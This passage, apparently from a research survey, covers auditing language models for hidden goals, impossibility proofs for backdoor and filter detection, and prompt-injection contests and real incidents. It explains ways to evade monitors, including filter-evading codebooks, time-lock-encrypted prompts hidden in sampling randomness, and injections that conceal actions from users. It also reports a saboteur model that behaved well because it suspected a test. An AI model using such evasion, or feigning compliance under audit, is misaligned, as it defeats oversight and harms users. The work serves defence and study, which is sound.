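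$$R_p = \frac{e(M_{p})}{e(M_{1})}$$

A high *R<sub>p</sub>* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already present. The restriction is necessary because a clean model also learns the behaviour when all the parameters are available.

The researchers first tested five small models that misbehaved only when the system message indicated that nobody reviewed their replies. One, for example, left out safety warnings. Ten attacks designed to extract a confession got the same results from these models as from clean ones. After fine-tuning with 5% of the parameters, each model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its clean counterpart did.

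The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they started from, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviour. Qwen3-14B had none of the AuditBench training, so a model with similar training but no hidden behaviour would be a fairer control.

Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely states that it has run code. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, *R<sub>p</sub>* was 0.64 for the false statements and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

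Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model. The useful fraction also varied. It was 3% to 10% for most of the small models, but 15% to 25% when they compared Google's Gemma 3 with other models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several fractions and decide which to trust. They would also need to think of the behaviour before testing for it, and a positive result wouldn't reveal the trigger.

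Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tests suspicions using only a model's replies. A base model is a language model before its makers train it to be an assistant. Amram gives the base model a description of an assistant with aim *A*, followed by a user's question *q*, and calculates how probable it finds the actual reply *x*. He repeats this with a description of aim *B* and compares the two:

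$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid A, q) - \log P(x \mid B, q)$$

One reply gives weak evidence, so Amram adds up the results from 30 replies. In the main test, a system message told a small model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully for now. Amram removed any reply that looked suspicious. The base model then distinguished the remaining replies from ones the small model gave without the message, with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which system message was used for each reply.

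The system message supplied the harmful aim, and the base model may partly be detecting that there was a system message. A vague description, saying only that the assistant has some hidden intention, separated replies written with the harmful aim from replies written with no message just as well. But it also perfectly separated the replies of a model told to love owls, which had no hidden intention. When choosing among six possible messages, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

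Goals trained into the weights may be much harder to detect. Amram cites a 2026 study by Lamerton and Roger in which audits without access to the model's internals largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty instilled by fine-tuning.

#### Comparing a model with its peers

Sometimes an auditor has seen odd behaviour and wants to know what inside the model produces it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the model with a panel of four others. They train a shared dictionary of features on the panel, then use it to reconstruct the new model's activations as well as possible. A second dictionary describes whatever is left over:

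$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - D\,\mathbf{z}$$

Here **h** is the new model's activations, **z** is the shared features active on the same text, and *D* is a matrix fitted to map **z** to **h**. Features that all the models share should mostly disappear from **r**, so a planted goal should be easier to find there.

Wu and Che planted three aims in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand and defending ancient astronomy. The leftover feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. Two existing kinds of dictionary, tried on only one of the models, ranked it 9th and 12th. Suppressing the top six leftover features stopped the behaviour completely.

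The ranking compares transcripts in which the model pursues the aim with transcripts in which it doesn't. An auditor would already need runs in which an assistant forwards invoices to use this method to find its plan to do so. Most of what is left over is also harmless, because models differ for many reasons. The second dictionary for Qwen2.5 had 6,723 active features on ordinary text.

#### Training a model to report its own aims

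The simplest audit is to ask the model about its goals, but the model may lie. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 more honest by fine-tuning it on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. None of the examples mentions hidden goals.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim in the system message and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, it had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden aim. They scored its answers by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The original model always denied having a hidden aim and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely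 admitted to one in at most 1% of harmless cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task.

Part of this effect may be disobedience, since confessing meant breaking an order in the system message. The extra training reduced the model's compliance with such orders from 72% to 61% when the user asked for something else. This explanation would not apply to a trained-in goal, which comes with no order to disobey.

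The method also requires a model that can describe its aim. A model can read an aim stated in its system message, but Li and colleagues note that a model could learn to pursue an aim from examples without being able to put it into words.

### How realistic the test models are

An audit can fail because the auditor missed the behaviour or because the model barely showed it. Before using AuditBench, Kane and colleagues checked for the second problem by screening 13 models, all smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B, with prompts that should bring out each behaviour. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts and at a rate at least 20 percentage points above that of the original Qwen3-14B.

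Only seven models passed. The six that failed included those meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russia. These six may still have the intended behaviours, since a subtle bias may appear in fewer than half of all replies. The failures also don't overturn the main AuditBench results, which used the larger Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that each of those showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did, which is a weaker requirement. Limited-parameter fine-tuning succeeded on all seven models that passed, but these had the clearest behaviour.

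Training can also damage a test model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 models that an earlier team had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The models followed their rules but had become worse at conversation, and some couldn't explain their decisions because they had learned to answer with a single word. The researchers trained new versions by a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, and these stayed much closer to the original model. The new versions that recovered the most general ability also tended to gain the most from one tool that reads activations.

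In the medical models, damage was linked to harder auditing for one bias and easier auditing for the other, so researchers can't apply the same correction to both. The racial bias was easier to detect in the activations of models that had kept more medical knowledge, while the gender bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

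AuditBench gives stronger evidence that training matters, because it holds the behaviours constant. Average success rates for the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers installed and concealed them. A success rate from one kind of test model therefore can't be generalised to all models.

### Accidental and carefully hidden goals

Researchers gave nearly all of these test models their hidden goals through a short round of fine-tuning. A goal that arose by accident during a model's main training could be spread more widely through the weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it might be harder to find. There might also be no clean earlier version to compare against, and both Egler's auditing agent and the activation-difference method assume that the original model is harmless.

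Comparing the model with other companies' models avoids that assumption, but it assumes that similar training methods haven't given all of them the same bad tendency. If they had, the tendency would look normal in Wu and Che's atlas. The best evidence on accidental behaviour comes from Kane and colleagues' tests on Gemma and Qwen. But other researchers had already discovered those behaviours, and falsely stating that code has run is more a bad habit than a goal.

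Careful concealment has had even less testing. AuditBench models were trained not to confess, but they were not trained to behave well whenever they might be under audit. One of Anthropic's saboteur models did something like this without any training to evade audits. In a test scenario, an employee ordered it to release another AI model without authorisation. It refused, after writing in its reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. Without that written reasoning, the auditor would have seen a transcript that looked like good behaviour.

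Another auditor can check a positive finding fairly easily by repeating the prompts and seeing whether the behaviour returns. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench's hardest group. If the audit detects such behaviours 22% of the time and has no false positives, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 8%.

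## Mathematical results on the limits of detection

Experiments test only existing detectors, so they can't show what a better one might find. Several groups have therefore tried to prove what no detector could do. Many of their proofs concern "efficient" detectors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. These proofs usually rest on a cryptographic assumption, an unproven but widely held belief that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution.

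### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

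If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any model with a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key produce signatures that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The altered model checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. It doesn't cover a bank that can open the model's files, where the signature check might be visible.

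When the bank can see the weights, the guarantee of undetectability is stronger but applies to fewer models. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, for two simple kinds of model, that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to the weights, the data and those random numbers. The first kind applies random wave-shaped functions to the data, and its proof assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), is hard to solve. The second is a network with a single hidden layer, and its proof assumes that Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern among a few variables in noisy data, is hard to solve.

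Later proofs cover larger models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the result for visible weights to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors for some deep networks that, according to Khilar's summary, even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot detect. This is possible only if clean networks of the same kind have equally exploitable inputs about as often as backdoored ones, so the attacker's advantage is knowing where to find such an input. None of these proofs covers a language model that writes text and calls tools.

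These results also concern detection, so the bank may still be able to protect itself from a backdoor it cannot detect. It could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly, although this is difficult if the company also designs the training. It could add random noise to each application to disrupt the trigger, but an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger trigger. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive it.

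### Detectors that assume nothing about the attacker

A different limit applies to a detector meant to work against every possible attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study an attacker who replaces some of a model's training examples with poisoned ones. The detector has to decide whether this happened. Its average error rate is *α*, and guessing gives an *α* of 1/2. They prove that a universal detector needs a training set of at least *N* examples, where

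$$N \ge -\frac{L}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)L}, \qquad L = \log\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

Here |𝒳| is the number of different examples that could exist, and *β* limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no limit. The required *N* grows roughly with the square root of |𝒳|. If *β* is 0.1 and the detector may be wrong 5% of the time, *N* is about 500 for records with 20 yes-or-no fields and more than 500 trillion for records with 100. A paragraph of text has far more possible versions than a 100-field record.

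An attacker could draw poisoned examples from a secret tenth of all possible records. If there are so many possible records that none appears twice, these examples look like a sample from the whole. A detector then cannot distinguish them from clean data, even if it has the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed.

The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it doesn't rule out detectors built for particular attacks. If poisoned examples never resemble clean ones, *β* is 0 and the limit disappears. Pichler and colleagues say detection can work in specific scenarios, but they criticise published defences because almost all were tested only on backdoored models and so have no reported false-positive rate. Microsoft's scanner, which looks for trigger strings the model has memorised, is one of these narrower detectors.

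### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise its trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs *D* and an original function *f* from a class *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* determines the trigger *x*\*.
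3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a share *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender can read the function in full and check its answers on other random inputs.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose *f* before seeing it, because an attacker who already knew the trigger *x*\* could make the two cases look the same. For example, suppose the functions answer yes to exactly one input. The attacker could choose an original that answers yes only to *x*\* and a backdoored version that answers yes only to some other input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that answers no to the given input and yes to one other input, and could only guess which case it was.

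With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(*F*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. If it is 1,000 and *ε* is one in a million, the defender fails roughly one time in a thousand.

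The defender uses the received function's answers on a small random sample to predict how the original function would answer the given input. These answers usually match the original's because *f* and *f*\* agree almost everywhere. The defender repeats the prediction with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the received function's actual answer. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to recognise when they arrive, although harder to find by testing beforehand.

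For defenders with limited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. The proof assumes that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient test can tell apart two programs that behave identically. Efficient defence is possible for some simpler classes of program. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely.

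These guarantees do not transfer easily to agents. A real attacker chooses the trigger, which may not be rare in use. The agents in *SilentCall* misbehave when the system message contains a date in 2026, so during that year the trigger would appear in almost every request.

### A filter that cannot decode a message

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLM Censorship* that a filter can't reliably classify a message without information about how the recipient will decode it, because the same words can carry different meanings.

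Suppose an email assistant may write "The invoice is attached" but must never write "The password is falcon". A user gives it a code that swaps these two sentences and leaves every other sentence unchanged. To send the password, the assistant now writes "The invoice is attached". A filter checking the output receives the same words as in an honest message about an invoice, so it must either allow both messages, which can let the password out, or block both, including the honest one.

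The user could have made the same kind of code with any other permitted sentence. A filter that never lets the forbidden meaning through must therefore block every sentence. In symbols, if Σⁿ is the set of all messages up to length *n*, the set of permitted messages *P* has only two possible values:

$$P = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad P = \Sigma^n$$

The filter must permit nothing or everything.

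The proof assumes that the model can apply the code, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter doesn't know it. It also counts a filter as successful only if it never makes a mistake. In practice, a codebook of 1,024 ordinary sentences conveys only 10 bits per sentence, so leaking a random eight-letter password would take four sentences. A filter that also reads the prompt, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may find the code there, but it can still miss a code that the user and the model established elsewhere.

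A prompt is harder for a filter to judge when it contains a program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as sending a file to an outsider. For example, a script might upload a password only if a long search finds a certain number, so the filter would have to know how the search ends. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also refuse any program it can't understand, though this will block some harmless ones.

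Even a filter that judges every message correctly can miss harm that comes from combining the answers to several requests. A user could ask in separate conversations for an email persuading someone to install a program, a program that records keystrokes in a file, and a program that sends a file elsewhere. Each request has innocent uses, but together they make a tool for stealing passwords. The user must know how to combine the parts, and the argument doesn't apply to a monitor that sees all the requests together. Monitors in the recorded-run benchmarks caught most requests that were split up within a single run. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, using access controls and monitoring users.

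### Filters with less computing power than the model

Operators usually want a filter that uses less computation than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can exploit this difference by hiding a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The request is locked so that opening it takes more computation than the filter can use.

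The disguise relies on the random numbers a language model uses to choose among likely words at each step. If "the" and "a" are equally likely, for instance, the choice can represent a 0 or a 1. The attacker replaces the random numbers with an encrypted request, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads like any other text from that model. A reader with the same model can recover the encrypted request from the words.

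The decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve:

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

Here *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The solver starts with *r* and has to square *t* times in a row, and adding more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's maker can use a shortcut because they know *p* and *q*. Suppose *n* = 5 × 11 = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40, keeps the remainder 24, and calculates 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. With large primes and a large *t*, the shortcut takes far less work than the repeated squaring.

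Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a matching source of harmful prompts and a model that obeys them, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the two sources. The model in the proof is contrived, because it checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle and carries out whatever it finds. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to all polynomial-time filters and requires only a weaker assumption. They also prove that some harmful outputs can pass filters stronger than the model, but only if something in the outside world later unlocks the harm.

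All these results concern filters that judge prompts and outputs without access to the model's internals. They don't rule out a probe that reads the activations after the model has solved the puzzle, or a check on the agent's actions, such as a list of approved recipients. Such a check can still work because, even if an instruction to forward invoices is well hidden, the agent needs a usable address to send them to.

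### What the cryptography of 2026 changes

Several of these proofs depend on the underlying mathematical problem having no efficient solution. The table lists each proof's assumptions and how the year's discoveries affect them.

| Result | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor hidden from queries | A secure signature scheme | Some schemes may be weak, but any secure one will do |
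| Backdoor hidden in visible weights (2022) | Continuous Learning With Errors, or Sparse PCA | No known break |
| No universal backdoor detector | None | None |
| No efficient trigger detection for all programs | Program obfuscation | No direct attack among these discoveries |
| No reliable filter for coded outputs | None | None |
| No prompt filter much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles, built from RSA | In doubt for RSA, with lattice-based alternatives |

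The main uncertainty is RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected schemes. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds that the public wording of the US government's advisory doesn't settle which schemes are affected.

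If a filter could factor *n* with little computation, it could use the puzzle maker's shortcut to read the hidden request, and the RSA version of the proof would fail. Ball and colleagues cite newer time-lock puzzles that could replace the RSA ones and are based on a version of Learning With Errors, a lattice problem.

In November, Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. It exploits the algebraic structure that designers add to lattices for efficiency, and it improves on older attacks only at extremely large sizes (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The 2022 backdoor proof relies on generic lattices, which lack this structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, says that problems on these lattices have apparently not been broken. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of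 Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) adds that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for them.

None of the proofs assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two papers refuted in October. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the new running time for *n* variables as 2 to the power *O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*). This is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, and cryptographic proofs generally need only that a problem take more than polynomial time. The paper estimates that algorithms of this type offer no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

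### Why detectors can still score well

Impossibility proofs typically show that for any detector, there is an attack it misses. This is compatible with experiments in which a detector caught the particular attacks its designers tried. Khilar's weight-reading method, for example, found triggers in ordinary backdoored models but failed on models trained to evade it. Its success on the ordinary models can't be used to estimate how often it would catch an attacker who takes precautions.

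The attackers in the proofs also have abilities that most attackers in experiments lack. In the cryptographic constructions for visible weights, the attacker sets the model's weights or random numbers directly, while most test models learned their backdoors from poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor installed through examples is easier to find because training has to learn the rule that recognises the trigger. Ordinary training can't learn a rule as hard as checking a secure signature, and someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct any rule it does learn. A malicious model supplier could therefore hide a backdoor better than someone who can only add bad examples to a training set. But existing tools may not be able to reconstruct the rule, and Khilar's evasive models also learned their triggers by training.

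### Threats that the proofs leave out

These proofs cover policy drift after a jailbreak less than the other threats. The backdoor theorems describe a fixed function, and the filter theorems mostly describe filters that judge one prompt or output at a time. None describes an agent that becomes more willing to break a rule as a conversation continues, so no comparable proof shows whether a detector can recognise that change.

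The filter theorems partly cover prompt injection, since an attacker could hide a locked request in a web page as easily as in a prompt. But they treat harmfulness as a property of the text or its decoded meaning, and a theory of injection detection would also have to account for the user's request.

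## Red-team trials and records from deployed agents

The attackers in the proofs hold secret keys or set a model's weights. Most people who attack an agent can do neither, but they can watch how it responds and try again. In a red-team trial, people or programs attack a defended agent in this way with its owner's consent. Records from agents in everyday use provide evidence about who attacks them, how often, and whether anyone notices.

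### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. On a subset of the attacks, models misbehaved on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours after a single query, and on nearly 100% after ten queries for most models. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives little protection against someone who keeps trying attacks that have worked before.

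*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that was limited to injections and added a requirement to hide them. Each participant controlled part of an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. Participants had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user no sign of it in its final reply. Software checked the tool calls, and a language model scored the replies. The harmful actions resembled the agent's current work. For example, participants had to make an agent that was looking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

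The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include attempts that participants abandoned without asking for a verdict. About 13% of the attempts submitted for judging succeeded, but participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to produce, information a real attacker usually lacks. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest. By the end, participants had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

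When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also met the contest's criteria for hiding it about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that a detector that reads only replies would have little evidence of the attack in about half of Gemini's hijacked runs. The tool calls record the action in every run, but a monitor still has to recognise that marking one email as read harms the user.

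Developers publish similar measurements for their new models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of injections in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model failed on about one injection in 35, compared with one direct attempt in 10,000. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not whether a detector would notice an attack. They also can't be compared with contest results, because a failure rate depends on how good the attacks are.

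Contests have a related weakness because participants choose which models and scenarios to spend time on. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that adapts its attacks but isolates one variable at a time.

### Repeated attacks in red-team data

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few distinct ideas. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one participant's template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. How well an attack transferred to other models also depended on which model it had first worked on. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A detector tested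 only on attacks collected from a weak model may therefore be untested on attacks that work on stronger models.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on how finding the same attack repeatedly affects training. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 tasks. One tool succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each set of attacks and tested it against three new ones.

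At worst, the model trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. A difference of eight tasks could be luck, but the researchers found the same pattern in three of their four comparisons. They attributed it partly to the tools reusing a trick once it works. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording.

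The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which had been chosen because simple attacks already worked on them.

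This experiment trained agents to resist attacks, but the same problem affects detectors. If most attacks in a test set are rewordings of one trick, a detector can reach high recall by recognising that trick. It would be more informative to measure recall for each technique, or on attacks by people whose attacks were not in the training data.

### A contest against named detectors

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) put detectors in front of an email assistant and told participants how the detectors worked. The assistant answered a user's question after reading a set of emails, one of which the participant had written. A participant won if that email reached the assistant, avoided detection and made the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. They received feedback on each attempt and faced no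 penalty for failure.

The table shows three detectors from the first phase: a Microsoft text classifier, the activation-based detector TaskTracker described earlier, and a judge, which is a language model told to look for injections. The share of teams comes from a data-theft task on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The number of tries is averaged over several tasks and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. The last column comes from a later rerun on 25,323 emails that had made an assistant call the sending tool.

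| Detector | Teams that got past it | Tries before first success | Recall in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, but teams could try repeatedly, and nearly a third of them got past it. If a detector misses 0.6% of working attacks and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 45% chance of getting at least one through. The number of tries varied widely, with an average of 506 and a standard deviation of about 950.

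When teams had to get past all three detectors and spotlighting at once, 17% succeeded. Spotlighting is a preventive measure that marks outside text so the model can tell it from the user's words. In the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened several defences at once. Nobody then beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini, but the result doesn't show which change helped. Some detectors also caught a smaller share of the new attacks. The original text classifier caught 42.5% of them, and the judge's recall fell to 96.5%.

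The rerun produced no false alarms on harmless synthetic emails. The researchers had used 300 such emails to set their thresholds, and even with no false alarms in 300 cases, the true false-positive rate could be about 1%. If any one of several detectors can raise an alarm, the combined system also produces every detector's false alarms.

The contest's attacks exposed weaknesses that older benchmarks had missed. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, failed less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks but on 32% of these attacks. GPT-5 failed at most 0.2% of the time on agent benchmarks but on 22.8% of these attacks.

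### What detectors achieve against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Dziemian and colleagues, found that attackers who adapt to a defence can bypass defences that had been reported to stop every attack. The case for using detectors anyway is that they stop careless attackers and make the others work harder.

The email contest supports this. In the first phase, about 24,400 emails made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted. Detectors flagged about 21,400 of them, or 88%, even though a fifth of the setups used spotlighting without any detector. Avoiding detection also seemed to make attacks weaker. About 19% of flagged emails made the assistant call the sending tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones.

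Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much protection a two-layer defence still gives when an attacker can try again. They tested jailbreaks typed by a user into two small chat models, so their results bear only indirectly on injections and agents. The first layer marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder after it. In the second, the same model reviews its own answer in a separate context before releasing it.

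The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 harmful requests. For the second column, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request. The last column covers 250 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones.

| Defence | Success with one fixed prompt | Success within ten attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
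| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The two layers prevented about 71% of the successes in the fixed test but only 39% when the attacker could try ten times. Most of this drop came from the extra attempts rather than the model's replies. An attacker that never saw the replies, and learned only that each attempt had failed, still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests against the full defence. Hiding replies from attackers may help less than limiting how often they can try.

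The protection also increased refusals of harmless requests, which doubled on Qwen and rose from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacking model was small, so a stronger one might do better.

Operators can look for the repeated attempts that attackers need to make. Hundreds of similar emails to one mailbox, or one user's repeated variations on a refused request, are suspicious even if a detector can't classify each message reliably. An attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts or targets would be harder to spot.

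### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have demonstrated injections against several commercial products. Kale and Vishwanath list three well-known cases:

- **Microsoft 365 Copilot**: one crafted email made the assistant send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.
- **An agent using GitHub**, a site where programmers share code: a message in a public discussion made the agent copy data from its user's private projects into a public proposal for a code change.
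- **Slack AI**, the assistant in a workplace chat service: a message in a public channel led it to leak content from private channels through a link that it showed the user.

Microsoft listed the Copilot flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. These demonstrations show that the products were vulnerable. Because the researchers who built the attacks also reported them, the demonstrations are not evidence that criminals used the same flaws or that a detector in the product raised an alarm.

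A detector would have needed different evidence in each case. With Copilot, a text classifier could have checked the email for the instruction, and a trajectory monitor could have linked an outsider's message to the internal data that left soon afterwards. The GitHub agent read a discussion, opened some files and proposed a change, which are all normal steps for a coding agent. A monitor would have needed information showing that the files were private and the proposal was public. Slack AI leaked the data through its reply, so a monitor that checked only tool calls could have missed the leak. A filter on links in replies would have been more likely to catch it.

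In *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, Brave's researchers asked Mozilla's web agent Tabstack to summarise a page. Hidden instructions on the page sent the agent to an attacker's form, where it entered the conversation history and submitted it. This attack should be easier for an action monitor to detect, because a request for a summary gives an agent no reason to submit a form.

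Security companies have also found injections that other people planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These pages are evidence that someone attempted the attack, but they don't show whether any agent paid.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, the internet company's threat researchers found programs on its hosting service that contained injections aimed at its own detection systems. Any monitor built on a language model faces this risk because it has to read the attacker's text. In response, Cloudflare tested how injections of different strengths affected several models' verdicts.

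### How common injections are

Security companies also publish telemetry, records that their products collect automatically. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts. Check Point interprets this as a sign that indirect injection is growing, because long inputs are more typical of attacks carried in documents and tool outputs. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, Check Point's promotional page for the report, presents this inference in a headline as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections.

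The length of an input doesn't reveal who wrote it. A user can paste in a long jailbreak, and a harmless document can set off a false alarm. If *q* is the share of prompts that a detector flags, *r* its recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the true share of attacks is

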